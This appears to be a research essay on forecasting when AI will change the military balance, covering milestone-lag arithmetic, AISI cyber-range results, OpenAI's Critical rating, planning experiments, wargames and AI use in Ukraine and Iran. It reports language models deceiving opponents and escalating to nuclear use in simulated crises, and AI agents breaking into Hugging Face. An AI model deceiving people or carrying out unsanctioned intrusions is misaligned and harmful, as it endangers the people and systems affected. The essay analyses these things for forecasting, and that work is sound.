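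Metaculus' *The Taiwan Tinderbox* (2024) gathers 80 questions on tension between the United States and China, nuclear risk and the supply of advanced AI chips. Including AI and war in the same series doesn't provide a forecast of one conditional on the other. Suppose forecasters give AGI by 2030 a 20 percent chance and a war by 2035 a 10 percent chance. Those numbers fit the belief that the war would happen only if AGI came first, which makes the chance of war given AGI 50 percent, but they also fit the belief that AGI would rule the war out, which makes it zero.

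The respondents with the most relevant experience were probably the 111 national security practitioners surveyed about AI timelines, thresholds and loss of control in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026). They included former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that a majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. A planner can't derive a date for a change in the military balance from this finding, because it is about how much danger to accept.

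The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* notes that the survey closed just before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Respondents might have answered questions about autonomous hacking differently a month later.

The closest model for a military question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in which panelists made several forecasts twice, once assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. The survey was the panel's ninth, following others on AI timelines and on security and geopolitics. It covered catastrophes, cybercrime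 and the spread of authoritarian government, but not the military balance.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10 percent of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| The same, by 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| The same, by 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

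Paired questions like these give direct information about the lag. In the rapid world, AI matches the best humans by 2030, yet about half of the century's risk comes after 2050. Experts who thought a catastrophe would follow such AI within a few years, or not at all, would have given nearly the same probability of catastrophe by 2050 as by 2100. A similar pair of questions about a military outcome would show whether forecasters expect a short or long lag. It would not prove that AI causes the difference, because a world of rapid progress might also have richer governments or worse relations between them.

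### One lag and four milestones

Suppose a planner wants to know when AI will give one great power a clear conventional advantage in a war over Taiwan. She has read a persuasive argument for a three-year lag between milestone and advantage, so she adds three years to the date of whichever milestone she happens to use. The table shows the date this gives for each milestone, and the lag each milestone would need if the advantage came in mid-2035.

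| Milestone | Date | Date of the advantage with a three-year lag | Lag if the advantage comes in mid-2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cyber operation | 2026 | 2029 | 9 years |
| Automated coder | mid-2030 | mid-2033 | 5 years |
| Metaculus's general AI | October 2032 | October 2035 | about 3 years |
| The panel's AGI | 2050 | 2053 | about −15 years |

The first row assumes that AI reached the cyber milestone in 2026, which is debatable. The automated-coder date is Lifland's median from April. His newer date for the superhuman AI researcher implies an earlier date for the coder, since an AI that could replace researchers could presumably replace programmers too. If the coder arrives by the end of 2027, the advantage in the second row would come by the end of 2030 instead of mid-2033.

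The forecasts run from 2029 to 2053, although the war, the two armies and the lag are the same in every row. A navy that expected the advantage in 2029 would spend its money on whatever it could field in three years, while one that expected it in 2053 could design a new class of submarine and have it at sea well before then.

The last column shows what went wrong. If the advantage comes in 2035, the three-year lag fits only the Metaculus date. Someone who had argued for three years from the cyber milestone would have been six years too early, and someone who had argued for three years from the panel's AGI would have been 18 years too late. To carry a lag from milestone A to milestone B, a forecaster has to correct it for the time between them:

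lag from B = lag from A + (date of A − date of B)

If the argument was for a lag of three years after an automated coder in mid-2030, the implied military date is mid-2033. That is 16.5 years before an AGI in 2050, so the equivalent lag from AGI is −16.5 years.

A negative lag is quite possible, because an AI that excels at finding ships and guiding drones might change a war while still falling short of the panel's standard for AGI in, say, psychotherapy.

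The −15 figure is still suspect, because it may not reflect anyone's beliefs. The formula for moving a lag works only if the same person believes both dates, but in the table, 2050 comes from a panel whose median member expects slow progress, and 2035 is the planner's own assumption. A panelist who expects AGI in 2050 might also expect automated coding, better sensors and better drones to come late, and so date the military advantage to 2047. Her lag would be −3 years. The other 12 years come from combining her AGI date with the planner's date for the advantage.

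### Traps in the arithmetic

The table treats the lag as exactly three years. If the lag is uncertain too, adding the two medians usually gives the wrong answer, even without the two widely separated dates of the earlier example. For instance, if the wait for a milestone has a median of ten years and the same chance of ending in each year until it ends, and the lag after it is independent and follows the same distribution, the medians add up to 20 years but the median of the total wait is about 24. Long delays in either part lengthen the total by more than short ones can shorten it, because no wait is shorter than zero. Averages do add, and here they are about 14.4 years for each part and 28.9 for the total.

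Another problem with the panel's date of 2050 is that it assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80 percent chance. The probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and the unconditional median must be later. It falls in the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. If the remaining probability were spread evenly between 2050 and 2100, that year would be around 2062, and a three-year lag would put the military date at 2065 instead of 2053. If most of it fell soon after 2050, the correction would be smaller. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

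Another result from the Forecasting Research Institute is easy to misread in the same way. Its median expert gave a 62 percent chance that a single event caused by AI would result in at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event occurs, experts give even odds that it happens by 2035. Together, these figures imply about a 31 percent chance by 2035, which a headline could easily misreport as "experts expect a major AI disaster by 2035".

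Milestone dates and lags may also be correlated, and the correlation can matter more than either median. For example, a milestone might be equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2050, and the lag that follows equally likely to be 3 or 15 years.

| Relation between milestone date and lag | Possible outcome dates, equally likely | Chance of the outcome by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2033, 2045, 2053, 2065 | 25 percent |
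| Early milestone, short lag | 2033, 2065 | 50 percent |
| Early milestone, long lag | 2045, 2053 | 0 percent |

The average outcome date is 2049 in all three cases, so publishing only the average would hide differences that matter to a planner for the 2030s. The lag could plausibly be either shorter or longer if the milestone comes early. If AI progress is fast because AI is good at research, weapons research might also go quickly, which would shorten the lag. But armed forces would be less prepared for an early milestone, which might lengthen it. A survey can find out which effect respondents expect to be larger by asking for the lag twice, once for a milestone in 2030 and once for a milestone in 2050.

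### Making forecasts comparable

When two forecasters use the same milestone and the same outcome, the difference between their military dates splits exactly into two parts:

difference in outcome dates = difference in milestone dates + difference in lags

Here are three invented forecasters who all mean the same things by "automated coder", "AGI" and "clear conventional advantage".

| Forecaster | Automated coder | AGI | Advantage | Lag from coder | Lag from AGI |
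|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 | 3 | −2 |
| Ben | 2042 | 2050 | 2045 | 3 | −5 |
| Chloe | 2030 | 2035 | 2060 | 30 | 25 |

Ana and Ben give military dates 12 years apart, but they agree on how long armed forces need after AI can replace programmers, so they should study AI progress to settle their dispute. Ana and Chloe agree about AI progress but give military dates 27 years apart, so they should study procurement and military history. If all three had published only an AGI date and a military date, Ana and Ben would have seemed to disagree about the lag as well as about AI progress.

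If Ana uses Metaculus's definition of AGI and Ben uses the panel's, Ana's 2032 and Ben's 2050 could both be right, and no amount of evidence would settle their disagreement, because it is over words. As thezvi notes, people also use "timelines" for anything from the arrival of an AI system to the point of no return, so a planner can't tell from two such dates whether the forecasters disagree.

To avoid these problems, a survey would ask each respondent, in one sitting, to date every milestone and the military outcome. Respondents would give full ranges as well as medians, including the chance that each event never happens. AI Impacts' experience suggests asking both how likely each event is by given years and by what year it reaches given probabilities, then showing respondents where their answers conflict.

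The outcome is the hardest part to define, because a military balance is rarely visible without a war. One option is to have a standing group of defence analysts vote each year on who would win a specified conflict, and to ask forecasters when the verdict will change. This has the same weakness as the panel's AGI question, because people would be forecasting opinions. Another option is to ask for the year of a more concrete event, such as a nuclear power publicly changing how it bases its submarines because it fears detection. Outsiders could score that, although a government might make the change for other reasons or keep it secret.

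Respondents would then give two probabilities for each milestone:

P(advantage by 2035 | milestone by 2030) and P(advantage by 2035 | no milestone by 2030)

Someone who answers 40 percent and 10 percent for the automated coder would learn a lot about the war from its arrival, but if she answers 21 and 19 percent for the panel's AGI, she could ignore that milestone. With answers from a few hundred people, researchers could also compare how much the lags vary for each milestone. If most respondents put the advantage two to five years after the automated coder, but anywhere from 20 years before AGI to 20 years after it, that would be a reason to use the coder, though a weak one if they had all taken their lags from the same scenario.

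## Controlled tests of cyber operations and military planning

For some milestones, forecasters can use test results as well as surveys. Researchers can give an AI a network to break into, or a battle to plan, and score what it does. Hacking tests are now quite good but planning tests are still crude, although planning skill would probably matter more in a war.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

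The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the most detailed public tests of AI hacking. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent attacks without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company's network. The agent starts with access to the network and must explore it and move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

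Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text a language model reads and writes. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

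The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts. This range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. The earlier version failed on it because it got stuck in the office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack a power station.

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models that score close together. If two equally good models finished 9 of 20 attempts between them, one would still finish at least three more than the other about 37 percent of the time. No model had finished the range before April, which is stronger evidence of progress than small differences in score.

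### Doubling times

AISI measures the pace of progress with a separate set of shorter tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding a weakness in a program. For each model it estimates a time horizon like METR's, set at the task length the model completes 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and in May AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

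The pace does not seem very sensitive to the choice of models. Leaving out any single model gives a February estimate of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months. A bigger problem is that the tasks have become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also timed human experts on only just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

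To keep results comparable over the years, AISI limits each attempt at these tasks to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that nobody can calculate their horizons. The limit has a large effect on any milestone date extrapolated from the trend. AISI puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching 20 hours would take 6.2 more doublings, or 29 months at the February rate, which would mean early 2028, but Mythos Preview finished the 20-hour range in April 2026.

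The two dates don't contradict each other, because on the range the model could use forty times as many tokens, the tasks were different, and success in 3 of 10 attempts is far below 80 percent. But if a forecaster conditions on "AI can carry out a 20-hour cyber attack" without specifying a token budget and a success rate, the milestone's date could be off by nearly two years.

### Zero Energy

AISI's ranges in the spring of 2026 were weakly defended and included a route to the goal planted by their designers. Zero Energy, a harder range that took five months to build, has no planted route. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The goal is to obtain an administrator's credential for the research network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre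 (NCSC) helped to review the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy cyber range every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the result on 1 December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* give the details.

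| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models received the objective but no hints. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which is strong evidence that it is reliable on this one network. If its true success rate there were below 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding every time.

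Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted. The AI Digest's forecasters also underestimated progress on hacking challenges in 2025. A planner should therefore be wary of a confident forecast that a cyber milestone is years away, even when it comes from the people who build the tests.

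*The AI Security Landscape*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that recent models continue a long-term trend rather than mark a sudden jump. It cites researchers who predicted in early 2025, roughly correctly, that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent within a year. This is some evidence that coding ability is predictable, but weaker evidence that success at intrusions is, because a model can master nearly every skill an intrusion requires and still fail until it masters the last one.

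A setup error made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. Both models could reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. The test therefore showed what an attacker could do once inside, and AISI plans to test attacks with and without that initial access separately. The autonomous cyber operation milestone, as defined earlier, covers an intrusion from start to finish. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy tested the initial break-in, so a strict forecaster wouldn't count either result as reaching the milestone.

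### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI uses its own cyber thresholds to decide what safeguards a model needs. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. The model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice.

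A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy resembles the second criterion, though it is a single simulated network.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described the decision as a precaution. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical. It named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. Diario TI reports that OpenAI gives GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

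The Critical level is easy to date as a milestone. OpenAI announced it on a particular day, and AISI's tests supported the rating three months later. Using AISI's date instead would change a forecast by only three months, whereas disagreement over the date of AGI spans decades.

The level has two weaknesses, though. First, OpenAI set the threshold and decided that its own model had crossed it, and a company that labels models as a precaution may announce the milestone before anyone has demonstrated the ability. Second, the label applies to one company's product, whereas the military balance depends on what both states have. An intelligence agency with an equally capable model would have no reason to announce it.

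Other developers seem to catch up quickly. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that on The Last Ones, open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about seven months. They are also cheaper. A 100-million-token attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although a low price helps little if the model can't finish the attack. The NCSC, citing AISI's estimate of a four-to-six-month lag, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. AISI found a lag of six to ten months in 2025, and its newer open-model study cautioned that the narrower gap might not persist after the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

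A short lag between two states limits how long the first can benefit from being the only one with such an AI. If the rival catches up in six months, but planning an attack on its air defences takes a year, the first state loses its lead before the attack is ready. Both states may then be better at attacking than before, with no change in which would win a war.

The closest thing to a published lag is a warning from the NCSC. In November 2026, it told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years and judged China best placed to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. That is up to 26 months after the Critical rating, but it is the lag to a single attack, which could happen without altering the balance between Britain and China. In *The impact of AI on cyber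 threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

A forecaster could therefore condition a forecast of an advantage in cyberspace on the Critical level. To use that level to forecast a regional war, let alone a decisive military advantage, the forecaster would have to estimate several further steps that aren't in OpenAI's definition.

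### Defenders who fight back

The Zero Energy network had automated protection when the models attacked it, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove the intruder. The Last Ones did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

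A calculation shows how much this omission could matter. If a security team has a 5 percent chance each hour of catching and expelling an intruder (an invented rate), the chance that the intruder is still inside after T hours is 0.95ᵀ.

| Run on Zero Energy | Hours needed | Chance of finishing before the team expels the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 | 11 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 | 45 percent |
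| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 | 76 percent |

Both models succeeded in every completed run on an unwatched network, but on this assumption the newer model would be about four times as likely to succeed against a defended network. Speed would therefore matter a great deal, though the success rates in AISI's test don't reflect this. The assumption is crude because it treats every hour of every attack as equally likely to be detected. A model that tried to avoid attention might take longer and still be harder to catch.

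Defenders are using AI too. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams built systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. The organisers planted 70 flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the teams together found 54 of them (77 percent, up from 37 percent a year earlier) and repaired 43, at $152 per fix. That left 27 flaws open, and an attacker may need only one. The final was in August 2025, so today's models would probably do better at both attack and defence.

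British agencies have tried AI on their own systems. AISI spent two weeks looking for configuration mistakes in a test version of its research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar trial in government. These trials show that AI helps defenders, but they can't show whether it helps them as much as it helps attackers. To find out, researchers would have to give attackers and defenders equally good AI on the same network and record which side won as the AI improved.

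### From a broken network to a military effect

A military attacker also wants the damage to last. AISI's Zero Energy test ended when a model obtained the administrator's credential, so it did not measure what an attacker could do with it or for how long.

NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise shows what this leaves out. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that some 1,800 soldiers and civilians spent seven days defending digital versions of their own countries in the 2026 exercise. The Irish had to protect a classified network, the national power grid and satellite communications from a team of NATO hackers, while alarming headlines and misinformation made the attacks harder to manage. One of the two Irish teams lost its virtual grid for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering it. On a range like AISI's, the attackers would have received full credit for causing that outage. In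 a war, a 15-minute outage might be enough if missiles were due to arrive during it, but otherwise it might be worthless.

Fearon similarly expects attacks on nuclear command systems to work only temporarily. The relevant measure is how long an attack's effect lasts compared with how long the armed forces need to exploit it. A test could measure how long the effect lasts by timing the defenders as they rebuild their network, but AISI's published cyber ranges end before that stage.

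The attacker also has to be inside the right network when the war begins. Armed forces isolate some of their most important systems from the internet, so a state may need a spy or tampered equipment to get in. It then has to keep its access, perhaps for years, while the owner repairs flaws and replaces machines. AISI's tests skip this preparation by giving the model a foothold. But losing access may matter less if an AI can take over a network in 15 hours, because the attacker can regain control quickly once it finds another way in. How long preparation took with older methods is therefore an unreliable guide to the lag.

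Military networks differ from AISI's ranges in ways that could help either attackers or defenders. Zero Energy ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services. AISI considers this unusual for a company today, but some classified networks may be set up the same way. Zero Energy was also small, with no real users and none of the outdated equipment that accumulates in large organisations. Real users make mistakes and old equipment has known flaws, which could make a real target easier to attack. Help Net Security reports that Haigh thinks the newest models could perhaps already break into some British companies' networks unaided. The next section covers attacks by AI agents on real organisations, which give some idea of how well such skills transfer.

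### Battle plans in seconds

The US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) are the best-known public comparison of human and AI planning. They began in 2025 at a battle-management laboratory in Las Vegas. Software companies build tools for one part of a commander's job, such as matching available aircraft and weapons to targets, and operators work through realistic problems with and without the tools.

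One task is to produce courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said that in one experiment, people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the AI took about eight seconds to produce ten. He added that the AI's plans weren't all completely viable, and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

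The Air Force reported better results from the third experiment. The tools produced plans up to 90 percent faster than people, who took about 19 minutes. Reviewers judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans.

The comparison favours the machines because the 97 percent is the score of the best tool, and the best of several tools will usually look better than it is. For example, if six tools each produced valid plans 80 percent of the time, and reviewers scored each tool on 20 plans, there would be a 35 percent chance that at least one of them scored 95 percent or higher. A fair comparison would use the best human team's score, or the same tool's score on a new set of problems. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 percent.

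A more serious limitation is that the test problems were small. The operators had minutes to match forces to targets in a situation that someone else had defined. A campaign planner has to decide which targets matter and what to do in three weeks' time if the enemy doesn't react as expected. A tool could be excellent at matching forces to targets and still fall into the supply trap described earlier.

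Faster planning may also be less useful than it appears from the figures. Where aircraft take six hours to prepare and reach their targets, cutting planning from 16 minutes to almost nothing shortens the whole process by 4 percent. But in air defence, where a commander has two minutes to respond to incoming missiles, the same reduction could determine whether she has a plan in time.

### Language models in simulated crises

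Wargames involve more strategy. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and simulated teams run by OpenAI's language models of the time responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their decisions were similar overall, but the models chose some actions much more or less often than the experts did, and the models' choices could be more aggressive.

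The models imitated human players poorly. When the researchers had them write out the players' discussion, the simulated experts agreed with each other far too readily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the team's actions.

These models are very old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current ones. Newer models also wouldn't remove a limitation of the design, which is that Lamparth and colleagues measured how closely AI decisions matched human ones. A strategist who was much better than the experts would also fail to match them, so a low score could mean that AI plans worse or better than they do. A high score would show that AI can stand in for people in a wargame, which is useful for training.

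*AI Arms and Influence*, a February 2026 paper by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, put three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six crises against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games total. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The models often deceived each other and reasoned at length about their opponents' beliefs.

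In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and no model ever chose to surrender or make major concessions. The win rates are more informative for a planning milestone than these results, which news reports concentrated on. Claude won two-thirds of its games against the other models. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one, apparently because it was passive until time was about to run out.

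Adding a deadline to the crisis was therefore enough to turn a model that reliably lost into one that usually won. Each model played only 12 games against other models, so the exact rates mean little, but the reversal is a reason not to use any milestone that treats strategic skill as a single number. A general staff that chose its AI based on the open-ended games would have picked the wrong one for a crisis with a deadline.

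Payne's games test strategy better than DASH in one respect, because the opponents adapted. But those opponents were also language models, and the simulated world had simple rules. Winning there doesn't show that a model would beat an experienced human, who might notice that an opponent stays passive until the last few turns.

### What a planning milestone would have to measure

The planning experiments measure different things, and people often run them together when they claim that AI "plans better than humans".

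| Measure | When it helps in a war | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | When decisions hold up action | DASH found a large advantage for AI |
| Number of options | When someone can pick out the good ones | DASH found a large advantage for AI |
| Quality of plans | Nearly always | DASH reviewers preferred the best tool's plans on short tactical problems |
| Success against an adapting opponent | Always | Payne tested models against other models, not against human staffs |

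The number of options is the easiest of these to overrate. If each option has a 10 percent chance of being excellent, the chance that at least one is excellent is 27 percent with three options and 65 percent with ten. But a commander who can't tell which are excellent and picks at random still has only a 10 percent chance of getting an excellent one. Checking ten options at five minutes each would take her 50 minutes, three times as long as the human team in the Air Force experiment needed to write three.

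A strategic planning milestone worth conditioning on would need the last two measures. By Benwr's standard, a strategically superhuman agent must outdo the best human groups, and speed alone isn't enough. None of these three projects tested an AI over a long campaign against an experienced military staff trying to beat it. Forecasters can therefore say that AI has passed people at producing short tactical plans quickly, but they can't yet give a date for the strategic planning milestone.

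Pruet and colleagues list AI that exceeds people at strategy, courses of action and negotiation as an open technical uncertainty, and connect such AI to the possibility of decisive advantage. They also suggest why it might arrive later than AI skilled at hacking. In their account of recent AI history, deep learning (the method behind modern AI) solves any problem for which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. A program can immediately check whether a hacker has obtained a password, but people would have to fight the war to check whether a plan for defending Taiwan is good.

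Pruet and colleagues also draw an opposing lesson from the same history, that researchers keep finding ways to turn problems people solve by thinking into problems a computer can score. Pruet and colleagues report that AI has recently forecast world events about as accurately as experts, and forecasting is part of planning. A realistic wargame could let AI practise strategy against itself, much as earlier systems practised Atari games. But the AI might learn to win by exploiting errors in the wargame. If the designers had underestimated how quickly ships run out of missiles, for example, it might become very good at naval tactics that real ships couldn't carry out.

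### Cyber skill or strategic skill

Cyber ability is much easier to observe. AISI can run the same attack twelve times, check the results with a program and publish within weeks. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and announced the result on 1 December. Twelve runs at the median cost about $2,000 in tokens. Other researchers could build comparable ranges, and there would be little dispute about whether a milestone such as "an AI takes over a hardened network with an active security team in at least half of its attempts" had been met.

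Military planning lacks a test that both sides of a dispute would accept. Umpires decide many wargame results by judgement, and armed forces have good reasons to keep the results of realistic exercises secret. Researchers would also need about 20 games to show reliably that a staff with AI wins 80 percent of its games instead of half, and about 200 to detect an improvement from 50 to 60 percent, which could still matter a great deal in a war. If each game occupied two human staffs for a week, playing 200 games in sequence would take almost four years.

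More steps separate a test score from a military outcome in cyber operations than in military planning. After breaking into a network, an attacker still has to reach systems that matter, disable them for long enough and have forces ready to take advantage. Any of these steps can fail even if the AI's test score is perfect. An AI planning staff that consistently beat good human staffs in exercises that resembled war would already have shown that its decisions help it win, though it would still need ships, ammunition and people to carry out its orders.

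An AI capability that is causally closer to the military balance may not affect it sooner. An intelligence agency could use a hacking AI within weeks, because a small team can run it in secret. But commanders might refuse for years to follow an AI's campaign plan, especially where it contradicted their training.

For now, forecasters who want a milestone they can date have to use cyber tests, and should use them to forecast an advantage in cyberspace. To forecast who would win a regional war, it would be better to develop a test of AI military planning, since none is public yet. A defence college could run a small first version by giving half of its student staffs an AI planner, playing them against the other half in the same campaign, and repeating the exercise each year with the newest model. Within a few years, the results would show whether AI was changing who won.

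## AI in recent wars and real intrusions

Armed forces and hackers have used AI against real opponents before the arrival of AGI, automated AI research or superintelligence. Unlike laboratory tests, these cases involve enemies who fight back and damage that may or may not last.

### Drones in Ukraine

Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot. AI can then steer the drone for the rest of its flight. The best-known figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, Ukraine would need fewer than two drones per success instead of five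 to ten. But she adds that precision isn't very high, and that the method works best when landing within a "reasonable radius" is good enough.

The AI involved is modest. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available models on data from the front. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War argued that the battlefield AI revolution had not yet arrived, because Russian and Ukrainian drones used machine learning only for limited tasks, such as locking on to a target or navigating without GPS.

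A high success rate also matters little if few drones have the software. In a 2024 Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, one supplier said it had sold over 15,000 units of its targeting software, when Ukraine could make 4 million drones a year. If all of them had gone into a single year's production, and each had made its drone five times as likely to hit, total hits would have risen by only about 1.5 percent. The supplier could confirm three destroyed tanks, though it said the system had also hit headquarters and supply targets that jamming had previously made too costly to attack.

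The software has since spread. According to the newsletter Trench Art, small explosive quadcopters got AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. This could decide a fight over a headquarters or a supply road that jammers used to protect. We can't tell from success rates alone whether AI has helped Ukraine gain or keep any ground. Russia has been adopting AI too. According to Defense One (2026), the US intelligence community's 2025 threat assessment highlighted Moscow's pioneering use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones.

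### Choosing targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began a joint air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System software to choose targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map, where image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets. An officer selects a target, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Staff can use Anthropic's Claude to question the data in ordinary language. According to press reports cited by The Decoder, Claude also suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance.

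US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air defence targets. The first day is a poor measure of what AI added, because planners could have prepared those targets long before. US forces struck an average of about 320 targets a day over the other 37 days. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

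Several sources claim large gains from Maven. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* quotes the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, on the scale of the campaign, and The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports a claim about warnings to aircrew. The other figures below come from CSIS.

| Reported effect | Compared with | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
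| Twice the scale | The opening strikes on Iraq in 2003 | Admiral Cooper |
| Ten times as many targets in a day | What was possible before Maven | CSIS |
| Targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition | Maven without language models | An anonymous US official |
| About 20 people matching a staff of over 2,000 | The targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war | An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023–24 |
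| Threat warnings in 2–3 seconds | 20–30 minutes | The head of Air Force special operations |

If the official's two gains multiply, staff could choose targets 50 times as fast as before, yet Cooper claimed only twice the scale of 2003. Both claims can be true because the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, crews and munitions, which Maven can't supply. The exercise result suggests that AI mainly saved labour. A military that once needed 2,000 specialists to run a fast air campaign might now need far fewer, which could matter more to a country that never had that many.

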